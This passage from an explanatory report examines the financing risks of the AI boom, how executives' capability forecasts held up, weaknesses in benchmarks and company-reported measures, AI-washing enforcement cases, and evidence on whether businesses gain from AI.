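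Real deals are more complicated and usually involve debt. In autumn 2025, xAI raised $20 billion, partly from Nvidia, and was expected to spend it on Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Circular investment deals by major AI companies spark ‘bubble’ fears* (2025). Bloomberg reported that up to $12.5 billion of it was debt, and that a separate company would buy the chips and rent them to xAI. The chips were the lenders' collateral, so if xAI stopped paying, the lenders would have to sell or rent out used chips to get their money back.

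In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres full of Nvidia systems. The plan shrank, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's next funding round. Nvidia's rival AMD offered shares instead of cash. Under an October 2025 deal, OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if it buys enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rises far enough. In effect, AMD's shareholders are paying for part of a large discount for OpenAI.

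In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examine 14 circular deals made since 2023. They put the total at about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The funding equals about two thirds of the promised purchases, and more than two thirds of the funding is debt. Lenders therefore have more money in these deals than shareholders do, which the simple example of a chip maker and a developer leaves out.

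Chip makers also guarantee the value of the chips that smaller companies pledge to their lenders. If demand for AI falls, used chips lose value and the chip maker has to pay just as its own sales are falling, so the guarantee is weakest when lenders most need it. Bankers call this wrong-way risk.

Suppliers can reasonably defend financing their customers. Manufacturers of aircraft and telephone equipment have long done so, and a fast-growing customer may be a good investment. In November 2025, Nvidia responded to Michael Burry's criticisms by denying that it relied on such financing to increase its sales. It said that its stakes were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backed earned most of their income from others. The claim about small stakes is weaker now, after the later $30 billion investment in OpenAI and the reported talks about guarantees for OpenAI's data centre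 project.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also defended CoreWeave in October, saying that it needed no financial support and that its "cost of capital is actually decreasing". Nvidia supplies CoreWeave and owns part of it, and he spoke in the same week that CoreWeave's bonds reached distressed prices. His claim about the cost of capital could have been right for CoreWeave's secured loans, which are backed by chips and contracts, but it was wrong for its unsecured bonds. CoreWeave's chief, Mike Intrator, told staff that signed orders would more than cover the company's debts, but that depends on whether the customers can pay.

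Fast Company Middle East defended the AMD deal and others like it on different grounds. It conceded that there was not yet much natural demand for AI, but described the deals as a long-term bet that let developers stockpile chips at lower cost. Developers' revenue has grown since then, which strengthens this case. A supplier that financed Anthropic in 2025 was helping a company whose outside customers then multiplied. The revenue growth is less reassuring about OpenAI, which still runs at a heavy loss.

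### Bills that stay when customers leave

Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and must pay much of that no matter how little its customers use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports a total of as much as $750 billion when chip leases are included. That equals about 11 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. A larger figure of $895.4 billion, also drawn from the S-1 filing, covers all of Anthropic's future spending commitments.

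Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed orders still to deliver, less than it earned that quarter.

A hypothetical developer takes in $70 billion a year, owes $45 billion for computing and spends $15 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If customers reduce their use by a third, revenue falls to about $47 billion. The developer still owes $45 billion for computing, so if its other spending stays the same, it loses more than $13 billion.

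How far the losses spread depends on whether the developer's customers moved to a rival or stopped buying AI. If they moved to a rival, it would need more computing power, and the cloud company could rent it the idle machines. The developer's investors would lose money, but most lenders would not. If businesses everywhere decided that AI was not worth its price, nobody would want the machines, and the loss would pass from the developer to the cloud company, and then perhaps to the cloud company's landlord and lenders.

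Anthropic is trying to narrow the mismatch by offering lower prices per unit of use to businesses that agree to spend a fixed minimum over several years. This makes its income safer and shifts part of the risk to those customers.

OpenAI has published no comparable account of its contracts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is so large that the first probably included deals OpenAI could postpone or shrink. The $600 billion averages $120 billion a year over five years, which is three times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue, and its subscribers can cancel in any month.

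OpenAI loses money, so it needs continued funding from investors as well as revenue from customers. Its suppliers share the risk that this money will fall short. Oracle, for example, agreed in 2025 to sell OpenAI about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, according to The Wall Street Journal, and has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its bondholders.

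### What the official assessments measured

The Bank of England modelled an AI crash for its July report. In its scenario, investors lower their estimates of what AI will add to productivity and profits, and US share prices fall by 45 percent over six quarters. Companies' borrowing rates rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to governments', and the dollar weakens. British output is 2.2 percentage points lower as a result. More expensive credit causes about half of that reduction, and falling share prices cause about 36 percent.

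AI companies make up around half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. Their shares would have to lose about 90 percent to bring the index down 45 percent on their own, so the scenario implies heavy losses in other industries too. Anyone whose pension is in an ordinary US index fund would lose nearly half of it, including people who never chose to invest in AI.

British banks would survive the scenario, because they had already passed tests of worse conditions. But government bond markets kept working normally in the scenario, and the Bank of England accepts that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not. The result may also be out of date, because AI debt has grown quickly since July. The November edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and put the hyperscalers'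 debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. It also found that the autumn's swings in AI shares had done little damage in other markets.

The Fed found that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity utilities, but it did not measure losses. Much of this exposure is lending to profitable companies that could repay it even after an AI crash, and the Fed still describes the banking system as sound. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, worries more about uncertainty over who holds the risk, because investors who don't know may sell every asset that looks similar. Fed staff have only recently begun to model AI scenarios, including one in which the technology falls short of expectations.

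The IMF's October stress test found that in a general crisis, banks holding 22 percent of the world's bank assets would fall below the minimum capital that regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The figure is not an estimate of what an AI crash would cost, but it suggests that banks have become somewhat less able to absorb one.

The BIS gave the most alarming assessment. In June it warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). One of its concerns is that companies may pledge the same asset more than once. If two lenders both count on the same $1 billion of chips, at least one of them has much less protection than it thinks. Investors also struggled to locate the losses in 2008. The comparison is less convincing for banks, which both the Fed and the Bank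 of England judge to be resilient.

### Railways and telecoms

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was also financed by promises to pay later. Investors bought shares for a small deposit and owed the rest as construction went on. Many had to keep paying after share prices fell by more than half. The railways remained, and the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850.

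The telecom boom of the late 1990s relied more on debt and on suppliers' credit. Lucent, which made network equipment, lent customers money to buy its products. When customers went bankrupt, Lucent had to write off loans, and its shares lost about 99 percent of their value. Global Crossing laid fibre-optic cable around the world and went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Its shareholders lost everything, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of the reorganised business for $250 million. The cables kept carrying internet traffic, but the prices charged for it no longer had to cover the original cost of the cables.

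The Fed thinks that AI investment may soon outpace the telecom boom, but it notes that strong cash flows have let the hyperscalers borrow much less than telecom companies did, at least until this year. They could therefore survive a fall in demand that would have ruined Global Crossing. However, AI servers, which take most of Alphabet's budget, would lose their usefulness sooner than fibre and railway track, which can stay useful for decades without customers. After a long slump, the assets that were still useful would be mostly buildings and connections to the power grid.

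## Have developers promised more than their systems could do?

Anyone who makes a ten-year loan for a data centre is relying on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Many of the boldest forecasts come from the heads of frontier developers, whose companies need that money. Enough of their deadlines have passed to compare their promises with the results.

The ten statements in the table come from people who have run frontier developers. Each describes something AI would do, not a launch date or a sales figure, and either the deadline has passed or AI met it early. The table includes at most three statements per person, because Elon Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars could otherwise fill it.

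| Who, when and where | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2019, Tesla investor event | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed. Tesla had none, and opened a small service in one city in June 2025 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), August 2023, interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel | In an hour's conversation, a model could seem like a "generally well educated human" | August 2026 | Met |
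| Musk, April 2024, interview with the head of Norway's oil fund | AI "smarter than the smartest human", probably within two years | April 2026 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025, blog post | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met, mainly in programming |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), January 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | AI will probably work as "a sort of midlevel engineer" | End of 2025 | Unclear, because he gave no test |
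| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025, Davos | Drugs designed by AI will "hopefully" be in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed. His drug company moved the date to the end of 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, same event | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Roughly met at Anthropic, doubtful elsewhere |
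| Altman, June 2025, blog post | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" will likely arrive | End of 2026 | Met |
| Altman, October 2025, livestream | An automated AI research intern is "plausible" | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own definition |

Four of the ten promises failed, two came true, and whether the other four came true depends on how their wording is interpreted. These counts can't show how often executives' forecasts succeed, because nobody keeps a complete list of them and people mostly remember the bold ones.

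Musk's predictions were the furthest off. In July 2025 he said that Tesla would probably offer self-driving taxis to half the US population by the end of that year, but at year's end it offered them in only two metropolitan areas. He also keeps pushing back his date for AI that is smarter than any human. In 2024 he said it was a year or two away, and he was still saying so in the clip that Justin Hendrix played.

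Amodei's 2023 forecast held up much better. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to play a character. The judges picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. An hour-long conversation is a harder test, but models have improved a great deal since that study.

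Altman's forecast about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, was right about programming and early about most other work. In *AI agents are here for real this time* (June 2026), Axios wrote only that effective agents for the workplace and home "might soon be a reality". The article describes a study of people who use Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing work to agents. Codex produced 99.8 percent of the output that OpenAI's staff got from Codex and ChatGPT together, compared with 63 percent at other organisations and under 17 percent for individual users. Everyone in the study had already chosen to try Codex.

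Eight of the ten statements contained a hedge such as "may", "probably" or "hopefully", which headlines tend to drop. If something that would "probably" happen doesn't, that alone can't prove the forecast wrong, but someone who makes many such forecasts should be right about more than half of them.

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the technology had developed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size matters a lot to a developer that has promised to pay for computing on fixed dates, though it hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether AI will transform the economy.

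### Ninety percent of which code?

In his best-known forecast, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, that he expected AI to write 90 percent of code within three to six months. In the same conversation, he conceded that he might be wrong about AI's importance and "high on my own supply".

Seven months later, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, checked the forecast against public statements and private conversations with Anthropic's staff. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent, and the company-wide share was closer to 90 percent if single-use scripts were counted.

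Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood objected more to these remarks than to the wrong forecast. It also pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to make progress look fast, and said it would trust a precise figure in one of Anthropic's technical documents more than his interview remarks.

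Redwood expected the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, which was probably about right. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). He was describing his own product in a post on X, so his figure is less reliable than an audited one.

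The rest of the industry was further behind. In the autumn of 2025, The Information asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI had written 20 to 25 percent of the code that companies used. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, though some programmers the journalists interviewed also had doubts. By March 2026 the technology blogger John Gruber had changed his mind, writing in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that he had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, but that 90 percent might well be right, or even too low.

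Gruber also noticed that AI was writing programs that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose a firm's programmers write 1,000 lines of code a week. If AI adds 9,000 lines of small tools that the firm would never have paid for, AI writes 90 percent of the code, even though the programmers write as much as before.

AI can write 90 percent of the code without making engineers ten times as productive, because they spend only part of their week writing code. If writing code takes 40 percent of an engineer's week and AI does nine tenths of it, that frees 36 percent of the week. She can then do about 1.6 times as much, or less if she has to spend time checking the AI's work. Redwood guessed that the real gain at Anthropic would be less than twofold.

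### What OpenAI means by a research intern

Altman announced the intern goal in an October 2025 livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He also wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach it, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had succeeded.

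OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had another AI system judge whether its agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. It left out the tasks that this judge could not decide, which can distort the reported success rate. If the judge can decide 60 tasks out of 100 and counts 30 successes, the published rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

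Researchers also had to help at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), therefore included a more demanding measure, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
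| Four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so some of the reported rise from March to October could have come from that change. For example, if researchers first delegated these two kinds of task in equal numbers, the overall success rate would be 52 percent. If they then learned what agents are good at and made four fifths of the tasks monitoring, the rate would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents.

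OpenAI met its goal in a loose sense. Human interns need supervision and often fail, so "intern" is not an absurd word for a system that completes about half of its short tasks alone. But the published rates in the table are for tasks that take hours, whereas the definition includes tasks that take days, and OpenAI judged its own success. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman has said that he would rather define "automated AI researcher" than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. If OpenAI published a test before the deadline, outsiders could use it to judge whether the company had met the goal.

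Some of its other figures measure activity. In August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a full day to the total.

The researchers clearly value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. In interviews, the researchers also complained of the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

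### Forecasts that were too low

People with nothing to sell often made more modest forecasts than developers did, but on several famous tests their forecasts were less accurate. This suggests that developers' promises were not merely sales talk.

In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model could then solve about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and about half by 2025, but Google's Minerva model reached 50 percent in June 2022. Progress on making image-recognition systems resistant to deliberate tricks, however, was slower than they expected.

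In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records put the chance at 2.3 percent on average, and AI experts put it at 8.6 percent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

OpenAI also underestimated its own technology. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. But in October 2026 it released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. One was a method for multiplying very large numbers in fewer steps than most experts had thought possible, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open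 problem in mathematics, followed a month later. OpenAI would hardly have promised so much less than it delivered if it always exaggerated to attract money.

Surveys of AI researchers have also moved towards earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare surveys from 2022 and 2023. The median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But rewording the question can change the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the shift between the surveys, so neither date is very reliable by itself.

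Some people who have no AI model to sell now expect more than the developers promise. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), a non-profit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's forecasters think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

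This forecast falls before OpenAI's 2028 deadline for an automated researcher, although the two targets are defined differently. That makes it hard to dismiss such dates as claims only a salesman would make, but they could still be wrong. The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which outsiders can hardly measure without the laboratory's help.

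### How a true result can mislead

A company can try a model on 100 problems and show the public only the five best answers without lying, but the public cannot tell whether the other 95 were good too. When OpenAI described how GPT-5 had helped scientists, it admitted that its examples were "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample".

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different ability from solving the problems.

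Benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models, can mislead in other ways. If a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not work out. Sarma and colleagues, in a text mostly drafted by language models and then checked by people, report such contamination across widely used tests. They also find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning models score so high that the test no longer separates good models from better ones.

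Even an uncontaminated test may measure something narrower than people suppose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half of the eight-hour tasks, and much office work lacks the clear instructions and checkable results that a test requires, so the horizon does not show that the model can do a day's work in an office.

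The test can also change between two measurements. METR revised its tasks in early 2026, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the results for seven models tested on both versions. On average, if one model's time horizon was twice as long as another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Anyone who joins the old and new results into a single curve may therefore mistake a change in the test for faster progress. Because the comparison covers only seven models, the true figure could be anywhere from just over 2 to about 2.6.

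### Who does the measuring

Costa tried to find out where the public evidence on AI progress comes from. His sample contained 71 measurements, most of them benchmark results, and 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. He classed only one as coming from a vendor. This contradicts the idea that every measurement of progress is a company's advertisement, although the shares do not describe all the evidence, because he chose the sample for a particular analysis. The 52 METR measurements all use one organisation's methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect every one of them.

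Developers control much of what outsiders would need for an independent check. Costa's sample included 27 closed models, which users can't download. He found no figure for the computing power used to train 19 of them, including every one released in 2026.

Almost all the evidence on automated research comes from the companies themselves. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has published its own figures, reporting that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. In an outside check, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase.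 But METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that their abilities are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. Buyers and investors who distrust the developers' figures will often find no better ones elsewhere.

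OpenAI's mathematical results are an exception, because the company published the arguments themselves. It withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. For many of the other results, it supplied proofs that a computer can check, so readers can verify them without trusting the company.

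### Firms that only pretend to use AI

AI washing is when a company makes false or inflated claims about its use of AI. Unlike an overconfident forecast, such a claim describes what a product does now, so a regulator can check it against the product. A wrong forecast is not fraud if the speaker honestly believed it. The best-known American cases of AI washing involve small firms that sold "AI-powered" services, not frontier developers.

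In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers over their claims about AI. Delphia, which paid $225,000, had told customers that it used machine learning on their personal data to choose investments, but it had never built such a system. Global Predictions, which had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000.

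The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, acted against DoNotPay, a company that sold a subscription to "the world's first robot lawyer". DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot did as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

A real AI product can also lead to such a case. Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Its developers had trained the software on academic writing, and the FTC said it was right only 53 percent of the time on ordinary text, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC's 2025 order imposed no fine but required Workado to have evidence for any future accuracy claim.

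## Do the customers who pay for AI gain from it?

A customer can buy an AI system that works and still gain nothing from it. The best-known evidence comes from METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon chart. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's models of early 2025.

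The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. With so few people the estimate is rough, and the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of nearly 40 percent.

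Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They had also worked on their projects for five years on average, so they knew a lot about them that wasn't available to the AI. Becker and colleagues thought AI might help much more on new projects or unfamiliar code.

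An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time spent on it by about 21 percent, though with wide uncertainty. The researchers chose that task, whereas METR's programmers worked on code they knew well, which may explain part of the difference.

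### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. This time those ten took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for two of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her one hour in ten. If she keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will find no saving.

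TFD's reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), fits this explanation. It estimated a time saving of 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some people may have refused because of the lower pay.

The refusals are evidence that programmers value AI, since they gave up paid work to avoid doing without it. But they may value it because it makes work easier. Some participants in the 2025 trial said working with AI took less effort, even though the group as a whole was slower with it. An employer who pays for the tool gains little from easier work unless the programmers also produce more or stay longer in the job.

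Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a display of her data in an hour instead of a day. She works eight times as fast, but gains less than a day's worth of value because the display wasn't important enough to spend a day on.

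Even the lower estimates may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### The 95 percent figure

The most widely quoted evidence that AI doesn't pay is a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) gives the report's main finding, that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It also quotes the report's claim that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots" were earning millions, while most had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact". These are different claims, because one company can run many pilots and succeed with only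 one.

The group reviewed 300 public AI projects and interviewed 52 organisations, according to Cambria Private Capital's *Crossing the GenAI Divide*. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) traces the 95 percent failure rate to a chart about specialised AI tools. About 20 percent of organisations had piloted such a tool, and 5 percent had put one into regular use. Of every 100 organisations, then, 20 ran a pilot and five of those succeeded, which is a failure rate of 75 percent. The rate reaches 95 percent only if the 80 organisations that never ran a pilot are counted as failures.

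A report of "no measurable impact" can also mean that nobody measured the impact. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach called on the group to publish its full data or retract the report.

The same report contains evidence that workers found AI useful. Forty percent of organisations had deployed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, far more than had deployed specialised tools. Fortune (2025) reports that staff at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, often without telling the IT department. Law Gazette describes a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month chatbot to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her organisation had installed. The tool would count as a failed investment, even though the lawyer was getting help from AI every day.

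The report therefore supports the narrower claim that companies often failed to get specialised tools past the trial stage in early 2025. Investors treated the report as a judgement on AI in general and sold technology shares (Fortune, 2025).

### What company surveys and accounts show

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own companies. Sixty-nine percent of the companies used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

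The executives used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average, so many companies may have used it too little to notice a difference. The answers are also fairly old. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* dates them to between November 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

A survey of 734 executives, mostly chief financial officers, published in May 2026 by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, found that most companies still made only shallow use of AI, mainly through subscriptions. The executives reported productivity gains that had not yet appeared in their companies' revenue. The researchers think this is probably because new products and customers take time to bring in money. Hale (2026) writes in *'The progress is real'* that by November some companies could not tell what had produced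 the returns they were reporting to Deloitte, a consulting firm that sells advice to companies in that position.

Company accounts are less subjective. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quotes his conclusion that AI had brought the rest of corporate America "zero financial payoff".

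Slok's figures don't fully support his conclusion, because competition can pass a real gain on to a company's customers. Suppose a lawyer handles 100 contracts a year at $1,000 each and brings in $100,000. With AI she can handle 200. If lawyers at every rival firm can do the same, competition may push the price down to $500, and she still brings in $100,000. Her output has doubled, but her clients get all the benefit. Her firm still can't cancel its AI subscription, because without AI she would bring in only $50,000 at the new price. AI developers can therefore keep selling to firms whose profits never rise.

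Software companies may already be losing money to their customers in this way. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 32 percent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI. Those organisations may save money, but only by spending less with software companies.

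National statistics should capture some of the gains that competition passes on, because they adjust output for falling prices. American output per hour is growing at its fastest pace in decades, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). But Federal Reserve research attributes much of the recent improvement to increased investment and to companies using their equipment and workers more intensively. A factory that buys a second machine for each worker produces more per hour even if it doesn't use AI. AI may have contributed to the growth, but the statistics can't yet show how much.

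### Do customers come back and spend more?

A company's spending on AI shows what it thinks AI is worth, even without an estimate of productivity gains. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. They are free to leave, which is a risk for lenders but makes their spending better evidence of value.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining quarter of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $19 a month each.

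Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now pay, in total, about nine times what they paid then, counting those who left as zero. The figure can be high even if most customers leave. If ten customers paid $10 each, nine left and the tenth now pays $900, the result is also 900 percent. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few companies could have a large effect on the figure. Their share fell to 21 percent in the third quarter, which suggests that the growth is not confined to them.

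Retention is also measured over a whole year, so it can stay high after growth has slowed. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again in the fourth.

Low prices make all this spending weaker evidence that AI is worth what it costs to provide. If a service costs $200 to provide and a customer renews it at $100, she has shown only that it is worth at least $100 to her, and she might leave if the price rose to $200. This matters most for OpenAI because of its heavy losses, although part of its spending goes to developing future models. Anthropic's adjusted profit suggests that its customers covered its operating costs, at least before the cost of staff shares, so their spending is better evidence.

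A company may also pay for AI out of a trial budget, to find out whether it is useful. At a private dinner for human-resources executives that Axios attended, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. If that company renewed its contracts before anyone had to justify the bill, the renewals would be weak evidence that it had gained from AI.

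Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were resisting the cost of AI and that one critic thought some free models were just as good. Anthropic's revenue still rose by more than $5 billion the following quarter. This increase is stronger evidence of value to customers than the growth before June, because at least some customers were now examining their bills.

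### Do organisations set the pace?

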